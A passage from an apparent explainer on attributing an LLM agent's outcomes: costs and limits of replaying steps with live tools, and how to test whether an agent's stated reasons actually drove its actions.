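| RICL | Whether hindsight makes the action less likely | Action probabilities and a short list of actions | Training |

Replaying steps is the most direct way to explain the return, but the computation required grows quickly. Trying five actions at each of 30 steps, with 16 continuations per action, takes 2,400 partial runs, and each run may involve many calls to a large model.

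Replay may be impossible when the agent uses live tools, because the developer can't unsend an email or take back a refund, and a web search may return different results the next day. Shen and colleagues avoided this problem in their main experiments by having the agent search a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Recorded tool results help only as long as the agent repeats its recorded calls, because a new search query has no stored answer.

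As a reasonable compromise, a developer can use a transcript reader such as TRAJDEBUG to suggest three or four steps, then replay only those in a simulator. If she has no simulator, she can still sample the agent's next action at each suspected step without running it. This shows what else the agent might have done, but not whether it would have helped.

### The agent's own reasons

Unlike Atari agents, language-model agents can also give reasons for their actions. These reasons are neither observation-based nor reward-based explanations, because nobody has changed an input or an action to obtain them.

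If the agent writes its reasoning before a tool call, that text is part of the action under *AttriGuard*'s definition, and then becomes part of the next observation. If the developer asks for a reason afterwards, her question is a new observation and the agent's answer is a new action. Either account may be accurate, but it needs testing like any other claim about the agent.

The developer can test whether the written reasoning influenced the tool call by editing the reasoning and sampling the call again. To test whether the stated reason is true, she has to change what it refers to. Suppose a language-model version of the corridor agent writes, "The arrow points left, so I'll turn left." She reverses the arrow in the agent's observation and leaves the mark in place. If the agent still turns left, the arrow did not decide the turn.
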